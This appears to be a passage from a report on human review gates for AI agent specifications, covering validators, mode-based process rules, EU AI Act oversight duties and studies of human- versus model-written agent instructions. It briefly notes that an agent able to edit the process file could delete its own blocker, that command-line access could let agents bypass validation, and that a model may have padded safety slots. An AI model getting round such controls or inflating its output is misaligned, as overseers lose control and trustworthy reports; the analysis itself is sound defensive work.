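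Eight automatic validators check the result. They flag vague words such as "adequate" and "timely", standards that aren't on a reference list, overconfident claims, and constraints with no one named as responsible. If any errors remain, the tool does not produce the PDF or send the email that would pass the analysis on to others. The engineer can always read and repair the failing version, but can override the block only by entering a justification, which the tool stores word for word.

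A CARE team could copy this for its guardrail file. An override with a name and a reason is a better record than a bare approval, because a later reader can judge the reason. But the tool accepts any non-empty text, so "ok" would pass. The validators also check form more than truth. A team could make them flag "where possible", but "assume the last 30 days" would still pass even if the assumption were wrong.

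Tetteh and colleagues also used STPA on the tool itself, treating the model, the validators, the export block and the engineer as controllers. The tool works under 29 written principles, of which 21 concern the analyses it writes and eight concern the system around the model, such as keeping logs. When Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 analysed the tool, their text touched on 18 of the 21 analysis principles and all eight system principles. The text from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini touched on 12 of the 21 and three of the eight.

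That comparison is less informative than it looks. The scoring relied on a keyword search, and the models had all 29 principles in their instructions. Over three runs, the weaker pair matched an average of 4.7 of the eight without any principles and 3.0 with them. Longer text also tends to match more keywords.

A separate test gives better evidence that the principles change what a model writes. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad answers, such as invented citations, and scored the replies from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (safe). The average score was 1.03 without any principles, 1.05 with a general list about being helpful and harmless, and 1.85 with all 21 principles. The task-specific instructions seem to have helped, although Tetteh and colleagues also wrote the scoring rules.

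Two results are a concern for anyone who wants to reuse the slots. First, DeepSeek V3 gave broken answers in eight slots, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable". The log shows what happened, but a reviewer reading the analysis could easily conclude that there was no danger. A specification should therefore distinguish "not applicable" from "not answered". Second, in the analysis of the tool, Claude Opus 4.8 entered an unsafe action in all 156 slots. These dangers may all be real, but one slot in four was empty in the embargo example, so the model may have added some just to fill the slots.

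The amount experts have to read also depends heavily on the model, and a team that switches models could quadruple it. For three hardware systems, including an automatic brake and an infusion pump, GPT-4o listed about 45 unsafe actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed about 183.

No practising safety engineer scored the analyses in the study, and nobody measured whether engineers who use the tool catch more errors or think before they override the block. Tetteh and colleagues describe the tool as an aid to expert review, not a replacement for it.

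### Rules that no agent can override

The export block is one fixed rule in one tool. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) presents a language that lets a team write its own rules about what agents may do and when a person must decide. The language is designed for software development, but an agent specification can go through the same process.

A team describes its process as a set of modes, each with its own tools. In their main example, producer mode allows editing and testing but not approval, while reviewer mode allows approval but not editing. The software enforces this by giving an agent only the tools for its current mode, and only a person can start a change of mode. In CARE, the helper agent would write guardrails in producer mode and could not approve them, and no one could edit them during approval. The drawback is that an expert who spots one wrong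 word would have to send the file back.

Within a mode, validators check the work and return a pass, a warning or a blocker. After a warning, the agent gets a limited number of attempts to fix the problem. A blocker stops the work whatever the other validators return, and no agent can override it. The language requires a human decision when only a person can resolve a violation, or when the agent has used up its attempts without reaching agreement.

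That isn't strict enough for safety constraints, because a wrong but well-worded rule may trigger neither. A CARE team could make every edit to the guardrail file a blocker, stopping work until a named expert decides.

Prifti and colleagues proved that agents can't skip validation or get past a blocker as long as they can't forge the signed tokens that permit a task to run, have only the tools of the current mode, and act only through the controlling software. Coding agents commonly have ordinary command-line access to the project folder, which would break the second condition.

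Another test examined whether running a process works better than describing it. On 191 real software bugs, a cheap coding model fixed 50.3% with no guidance and the same share with written guidance. It fixed 67.0% when software checked each fix against that guidance and sent violations back. A simple checking loop without the new language did about as well. This is decent evidence for automatic checking but not for human approval, since no person took part and the blockers were off.

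The language doesn't specify who may change the process description itself. If the helper agent can edit that file, it can delete the blocker that applies to it, so the file needs an owner too. A valid description can still contain unwise rules, and people often misjudge what formal rules allow, so a team shouldn't rely on reading the file. It is safer to have an agent try to change a guardrail without approval and see whether the attempt fails.

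### Who answers for a domain fact

People can decide that an agent must never return embargoed data, but whether a particular dataset is under embargo is a fact that their approval doesn't change. The named owner of a domain fact is therefore responsible only for choosing its source, checking the fact against that source, and correcting the specification when the source changes.

CARE asks teams to state which knowledge counts as authoritative, but has no rule that ties each source to a person. A short register would be enough. For the dataset agent it might begin like this:

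| Fact | Authoritative source | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a dataset is under embargo | The owners' current record | Data manager |
| How near-real-time and reprocessed data differ | The data producer's documentation | Earth scientist |
| Whether the catalogue can filter by date | Technical documentation and a trial query | Developer |

The register also helps with facts that the helper agent supplies from its own training. These facts do not come from the interview, so they should stay out of the specification until the responsible person finds a source for them. Tetteh and colleagues similarly require the model to mark every safety standard it cites so that someone can verify it.

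Sources can conflict, as when the catalogue lists a dataset as released but its owners have just extended the embargo. In the register, the owners' record is the authority, so the catalogue is wrong and nobody needs to debate it at the gate.

### Rules for disputes between reviewers

Some disagreements remain after everyone has read the same source. The language of Prifti and colleagues lets a team choose in advance how many validators must agree. They simulated three validators that were right only half the time, the worst case they considered:

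| Approval requires | Bad work approved | Good work refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any one validator | 10.5% | 52.5% |
| A majority | 6.1% | 64.9% |
| All three | 1.6% | 87.6% |

Good work fails so often even under the first rule because any validator can still stop everything by raising a blocker. Human experts should be right far more often than this, so only the direction of the trade-off applies to them. Requiring everyone to agree lets less bad work through but causes more delay. That is usually the better choice for safety constraints, because a delay is obvious to everyone, while a wrong rule may go unnoticed.

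Unanimity does less good when reviewers overlook the same things. Prifti and colleagues give a formula for the share of errors that every reviewer misses:

M = ρp + (1 − ρ)pᴷ

Here K is the number of reviewers, p is the share of errors that each one misses, and ρ is the probability that they share a blind spot on a given error. Suppose three reviewers each miss two thirds of the errors, roughly the rate in the inspection studies. If they never share a blind spot, 30% of the errors get past all three. With ρ at 0.3, a value that Prifti and colleagues use only as an illustration, 41% do, and veto power can't stop those errors because no reviewer has noticed them.

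Reviewers also shouldn't settle factual disputes by vote, such as a dispute over when an embargo ends. The person responsible should go back to the source. If the source doesn't settle the question, the specification should treat it as unsettled and tell the agent to warn the user.

The team should name the person who will decide disputes about safety constraints before any arise. That person should write down the reason for each decision and the losing argument, so that a later reviewer can reopen the question if the facts change. The helper agent can set out both positions but shouldn't have a vote.

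Until then, the reviewers should ask which temporary rule leads to the smaller loss, and sometimes it will be the looser one. The stricter rule works for embargoes, where withholding a dataset for a week does little damage, but it could be a mistake for the flood-mapping agent. Suppose one expert wants to forbid images more than three days old, and another wants to allow them with a warning. During a flood, the stricter rule could leave a rescue team with no map. The first row of the STPA table covers such cases, where failing to act is unsafe.

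If an expert wants a check that the developer considers too slow, a project lead can reasonably decide how long users should wait, but shouldn't be able to drop a safety constraint to save time. If the agent can't be both fast enough and safe enough, the remaining choice is to give it a narrower job.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

European law also sets requirements for people who oversee AI, but mostly at a later stage than a CARE gate. The consolidated text of the EU AI Act on the European Commission's *Article 14* page covers only the oversight of high-risk AI systems while they are in use. These include systems with uses listed in the Act's Annex III and some safety components of regulated products. An agent that searches for Earth science data would probably not count as high-risk.

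For systems that do, the provider must make it possible for the people in charge of oversight to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026, and the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give late technical standards as one reason. The duties will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to the amended article on ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I.

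A team that specifies a high-risk agent should still consider Article 14 at the gate. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must build in the oversight measures or identify them for the organisation that will use it. So the guardrail file is a sensible place to state who can stop the agent and how.

The duty about automation bias is the hardest to define precisely. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss the difficulty of enforcing a requirement of awareness. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The evidence on superficial review partly supports that concern. Some programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* relied on the automatic checks despite a warning about their limits. Reviewers who know about automation bias may still skim when they have many rules to approve and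 little time.

Article 14 sets a more concrete rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under the law. CARE's joint review has no such rule, but a team could choose to require separate confirmation of its safety constraints.

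## How agents perform when people or models write their instructions

Clear ownership is worth having for accountability alone, but teams that ask their experts for hours of review will also want to know whether that review makes the agent work better. NASA has published one test of an agent designed with CARE, and other groups have compared agents that follow human-written instructions with agents that follow model-written ones. None of these tests compared a model's draft with the same draft after experts had corrected it, so they provide only indirect evidence about the gates.

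### NASA's two search agents

Ramachandran and colleagues compared the CARE dataset agent with a simpler one that had the same language model and search tool.

The measure was Recall@K, the share of the expected datasets that appear among an agent's first K results:

Recall@K = |E ∩ R| / |E|

Here E is the set of datasets that a good answer should include, and R is the set of the first K datasets the agent returned. Suppose an expert expects datasets A, B, C and D, and the agent returns A, X, C, Y and Z in that order. Recall@1 is 1/4, because the first result is one of the four expected datasets. Recall@3 and Recall@5 are both 2/4. No agent could score above 1/4 on Recall@1 for this question, since only one dataset can come first. So when questions have several right answers, low Recall@1 scores are partly due to how the measure is defined.

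The agents answered two sets of questions. A language model wrote 621 synthetic questions from research papers that cite a known dataset, and an automatic loop searched the catalogue until it found that dataset. Each synthetic question has one correct answer that a search can reach. Experts wrote the other 43 questions. Ramachandran and colleagues call these two tests "gates" as well, but they benchmark the agent and involve no document approval. The synthetic test came first, as a low-effort check for over-engineering. If the CARE agent had done worse than the simple agent, the team would have gone back to the design.

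| Questions | Agent | Recall@1 | Recall@3 | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Synthetic (621) | CARE | 71.7% | 83.6% | 85.2% |
| Synthetic (621) | Simple | 69.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% |
| Expert (43) | CARE | 7.8% | 22.6% | 27.2% |
| Expert (43) | Simple | 9.7% | 15.6% | 20.2% |

The CARE agent did better in five of the six comparisons and worse on Recall@1 for the expert questions. Ramachandran and colleagues emphasise Recall@5 for that set because the experts usually look at the first five results and so considered it the most useful measure. That reason is sensible, but it isn't clear whether the experts chose the measure before anyone had seen the scores.

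### How much chance could explain

On the synthetic questions, the CARE agent's lead of 2.6 points at Recall@1 amounts to about 16 questions out of 621. If the agents had answered two separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

√[(0.717 × 0.283 + 0.691 × 0.309) / 621] ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 points. The lead is about one standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

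Both agents answered the same questions, so a paired test could show more clearly whether chance explains the difference between them. Such a test counts only the questions on which exactly one agent succeeded. The published averages are consistent with the CARE agent succeeding on 28 of 40 such questions, which would be unlikely by chance, or on 108 of 200, which could easily happen by chance.

The expert set is too small for much analysis. One fully correct answer moves the average by 2.3 points, so the seven-point lead at Recall@5 amounts to three questions and the deficit at Recall@1 to less than one.

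Even a firm result wouldn't show how much the gates contributed, because the experts' knowledge, the background files or the planned prompt could each improve a search without anyone reviewing the drafts. Testing a third agent built from the unreviewed drafts would have helped separate the effect of review. Ramachandran and colleagues leave the question of which phases and artifacts matter most to future work.

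### Human and model instructions compared

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 software projects. The agents worked with the developers' own instruction file, a file that the agent's setup command had generated, or no file.

The other studies tested skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent can open when a task needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 87 tasks from fields such as natural science, finance and cybersecurity. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tested skills in investment management, and *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) tested them in data science. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 75 of the SkillsBench tasks to test an agent that turns its own experience into skills.

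| Test | No instructions | Model-written | Human-written or curated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, average of four agents | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Li and colleagues, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Li and colleagues, Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Li and colleagues, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |
| Bek and colleagues, mean score from 0 to 1 | 0.366 | 0.371 | 0.528 |
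| Huang, average of nine model set-ups | 68.3% | 67.5% | Not tested |
| Lin and colleagues, MUSE agent | 47.0% | 53.4% | 59.7% |

Agents performed better with human-written or curated instructions than with model-written ones in every test that included both, but the size of the advantage varied widely. The smallest was in Gloaguen and colleagues' study, where developers' files beat generated ones by about four percentage points (7% in relative terms, p = 0.038). The evidence for this advantage is suggestive at best, because the study made three comparisons on the same tasks and each agent attempted each task only once. Neither kind of file differed significantly from having no file. Claude Code did best without any file, and Codex with GPT-5.2 did equally well with either kind. Developers' files raised the cost of running the agents by up to about a fifth, and generated files raised it by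 23% on average.

The SkillsBench gap is much larger. In the current version of the benchmark, curated skills added 18 to 25 points for these three agents, while skills the agents wrote for themselves took away 8 to 12. Huang and Bek and colleagues cite an earlier version with 86 tasks, in which curated skills added about 16 points and self-written ones made no difference on average. The finding that self-written skills do harm is therefore less settled than the finding that they don't help.

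### Missing knowledge

The setup commands that generated the instruction files read the project's code and documents but didn't ask anyone for information. Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the generated files merely repeated what an agent could find for itself. To check, they deleted all the other documentation from the projects and ran three of the four agents again. This time the generated files improved performance by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. The generated files therefore contained useful information, but it had duplicated the existing documentation, whereas the developers had apparently written down some things that the projects' other files didn't contain.

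The MUSE results are consistent with this. The agent first attempted each task without skills, then turned its usable runs into skills for later attempts. This produced skills for 47 of the 75 tasks. On those 47, the agent scored 74.9% without skills, 81.2% with human-written skills and 85.2% with its own. Because it was tested on the same tasks it had learned from, some of the gain from its own skills may come from remembering those tasks.

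The published averages also imply that on the other 28 tasks, the agent scored zero without skills and about 24% with human skills. All of the human skills' overall advantage came from tasks the model couldn't do by itself and so had no experience to write down.

Unlike the models that wrote the generated files in the table, a CARE helper agent asks people questions. Its unreviewed draft should therefore contain knowledge that those files lacked, and could perform much better. If so, some of the benefit of human knowledge would come from the interview, before any expert reads the draft. None of these studies can show how much more expert review at the gate would add.

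### Wrong instructions that agents followed

Some of the harm in SkillsBench did not come from the content of the skills. Li and colleagues examined a small set of runs with extreme results. In ten of the Codex and Gemini CLI runs, the agent never opened or mentioned the skill written for it. In a Claude Code run, the agent used up the session writing the skill before it had delivered its answer.

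Bek and colleagues' agents opened their own skills in 97.7% of cases, but their scores hardly changed. They used about twice as many tokens as agents without skills.

When agents do read their instructions, they tend to follow them. In the study by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents used the software tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when their instructions mentioned it and almost never when they didn't. Agents will probably follow mistaken instructions too, and two of the studies contain examples.

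In one SkillsBench task, an agent had to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The skill it received wrongly stated, as a "critical gotcha", that the coordinates were in millimetres, and included a script to convert them. In both runs, the agent used the script without questioning it and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand, though every other step was right. The curated skill had included a warning against this assumption.

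A reviewer who knew the data could have fixed this by changing one line. But ten days after these runs, the maintainers changed the test to also accept the answer in millimetres, so the correct unit may not have been obvious. At a gate, somebody would at least have had to choose a unit and record the choice.

Huang found a conflict between general and specific instructions. One task required the agent to fill in missing ages with the median, but the agent followed the generated skill's advice to copy the previous value in the column. Adding a line that gave the task priority over the skill fixed 12 of the 23 cases in which the skill had turned a success into a failure, but it also caused new failures. An expert reading the skill might have noticed that the advice was too general, but it sounds reasonable on its own, so it is also the sort of rule that reviewers approve.

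### Other advantages of the human text

It would be wrong to credit the whole difference to human authors, because the human text often had other advantages.

SkillsBench rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and took its skills from the top quarter for quality. These choices are reasonable for a skills benchmark, but they make the average gain larger than a team should expect from ordinary human instructions. SkillsBench also screened the task descriptions, but not the skills, for AI-written text, so some curated skills may have started as model drafts.

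The same uncertainty applies to the developers' files. Gloaguen and colleagues used a detector and compared lengths to show that these files differed from the generated ones, and concluded that people had probably written or edited them. Some may therefore be model drafts that a developer corrected. Those are the files of most interest here, but the study can't separate them from the rest.

In FinSkillBench, the curated packages included tested programs for jobs such as finding the best mix of investments. Agents without skills didn't have those programs. The gain was 0.278 in portfolio construction, which depends mostly on the programs, but only 0.054 in fundamental analysis, which relies more on reading company filings. Much of the overall gain probably came from the programs.

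Lin and colleagues also tested their agent on a second benchmark, where it scored 43% without skills, 48% with its own and 72% with human ones. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators made the human skills by refining existing ones, removing parts that agents didn't need, and using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check that each skill enabled an agent to complete its task. The 72% is therefore the score for revised and tested human text, while the agent's own skills had only automatic checks.

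In Huang's study, nobody edited the generated skills, and there was no expert-written version for comparison. The models already succeeded on more than 80% of attempts at half of the 56 tasks, which left little room for any instructions to help. When Huang gave the models irrelevant instructions of the same length, about setting up office supplies, they scored 66.9%, almost the same as with the data-science skills. The skills' content evidently added very little, but instructions from a good expert might not have added much either.

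### What happens when somebody revises the draft

Revision can improve a model's draft considerably, even when no person takes part. In *SkillRevise* (2026), a model studies records of an agent's runs and rewrites the skill. With GPT-5.5, successes rose from 31 of 86 SkillsBench tasks without skills to 47 after one revision and 53 after three. First drafts were less reliable, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 55 of 206 tasks without skills but only 47 with unrevised drafts. In *SkillAxe* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026), models diagnosed and refined their own skills without correct answers to learn from, and closed 47% to 67% of the gap to human-authored skills.

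If experts improved a draft by a similar amount, a second pass by a model might have done the same for much less money, though the two kinds of revision probably fix different things. A record of failed runs can show that a command doesn't work, but a search that returns embargoed data looks like a success unless a test checks for that.

There is less evidence on human correction. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system for updating clinical guidelines in which AI agents draft recommendations and experts take part. With the full system, 83% of the drafted recommendations exactly matched the reference standard. The figure fell to 50% when the researchers removed the human expert, an AI reviewer and an AI assistant together. The drop therefore supports having some kind of review in medicine, but it doesn't show that the reviewer must be human.

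*PaperClaw* (2026) compares a research paper that a system wrote alone with one that a person steered at every gate. Both scored 7.0 for quality, but they were on different topics, so the comparison is little more than an anecdote. Another unsupervised draft stalled before it had any results and scored 3.0. *PaperClaw* takes this as a sign that people help most when a run goes badly.

In *SkillLens*, Yan, Lian and colleagues (2026) studied people who revise agents' skills with a model's help. The 20 participants used either the researchers' new review tool or a simpler one, and those with the new tool found the work easier. The study can help a team choose a review tool, but it can't show how agents would have performed with unreviewed skills because both groups reviewed them. Interviews with five developers also showed that a correction that fixes one case can break others that used to work.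 Stage gates would have the same problem, so someone has to check the old cases again.

*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) tested curated skills against versions rewritten by a model. A small model succeeded on 42.5% of attempts with the original skills and 29.2% with a structured rewrite. A larger model fell from 64.2% to 55.8%. The confidence intervals overlap because there were only 40 tasks. Still, a helper agent does roughly the same kind of rewriting when it normalises an expert's answers, which is a reason to test the resulting agent with the expert's original wording as well as the tidied version.

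### An experiment that would isolate the gate

To measure what a gate adds, researchers should start with one interview and one draft, and change only what happens next. In this proposed design, each project produces four versions of the specification:

| Version | What happens after the helper agent's draft | What a comparison with the gate version tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed | It goes straight into the prompt | Whether review improves anything |
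| Machine revision | A model revises it using the transcript and trial runs | Whether the improvement needs people |
| Longer interview | The experts answer more questions but never see the draft, and the helper agent updates it | Whether the benefit comes from reading the draft or just from more expert time |
| Gate | An expert and a developer correct and approve it | |

The third version, the longer interview, is easy to leave out, but it tests whether a review helps only by giving the expert more time to mention new facts. A review takes several hours of an expert's time. If a longer interview worked equally well, the team could use those hours to ask better questions. The team should randomly assign different experts to the longer interview and the review, because experts who have already read a draft can't set it aside when interviewed.

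The same software should turn each version into a prompt, with the same model and tools. The researchers should also try several target agents. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same skills with nine combinations of model and agent software. On 37% of the tasks, a skill helped some combinations and hurt others. A result from one agent could therefore mislead a team that uses another.

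Experts who have seen none of the versions should write the test cases, ideally before the drafts exist. Otherwise a wrong rule in a draft could become the expected answer. The cases need to include requests the agent should refuse. In the embargo example, changing "avoid returning embargoed data where possible" back to "never" would probably have no effect on Recall@K, even if it was the most important correction in the review. Ten requests that match only embargoed data would be much more likely to reveal the difference.

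The researchers should report violations of safety constraints separately from the average score, because a rare but serious failure would barely change the average. If an agent commits no violations in 100 independent test requests, its true violation rate could still be about 3%, so important prohibitions need many test cases.

A separate panel should compare every version with the interview transcript and count the errors that the reviewers fixed, missed and introduced. This would show why a score changed. It could also reveal good reviews that didn't raise the agent's scores, for instance because the reviewer fixed a bad rule that the model had happened to ignore.

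The main expense would be the number of projects. Thousands of test questions about one agent would measure that agent precisely but would still reflect only one draft and one group of reviewers. Suppose the benefit of review varies between projects with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average benefit of 5 points, the researchers would need about

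(2.8 × 10 / 5)² ≈ 31 projects

where 2.8 is the usual multiplier for that chance of detection at the 5% significance level. For a benefit of 10 points, about eight projects would be enough. Reviewers would also know that they were in an experiment and might read more carefully than usual, so the result would be closer to what gates can achieve than to what they achieve under a deadline.

A CARE team could run a version that takes much less effort, using its past work. The artifacts are already under version control. If the team saved the helper agent's first draft of the guardrails before anyone corrected it, the team can restore that draft, leave every other file as approved, and regenerate the prompt. Running the resulting agent and the approved one on the same questions would show what the corrections at that gate changed. This comparison wouldn't account for the extra expert time or for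 what a machine revision might have achieved. But it needs no new interviews, and NASA could start with the dataset agent and its 43 expert questions, plus a set of requests the agent should refuse.
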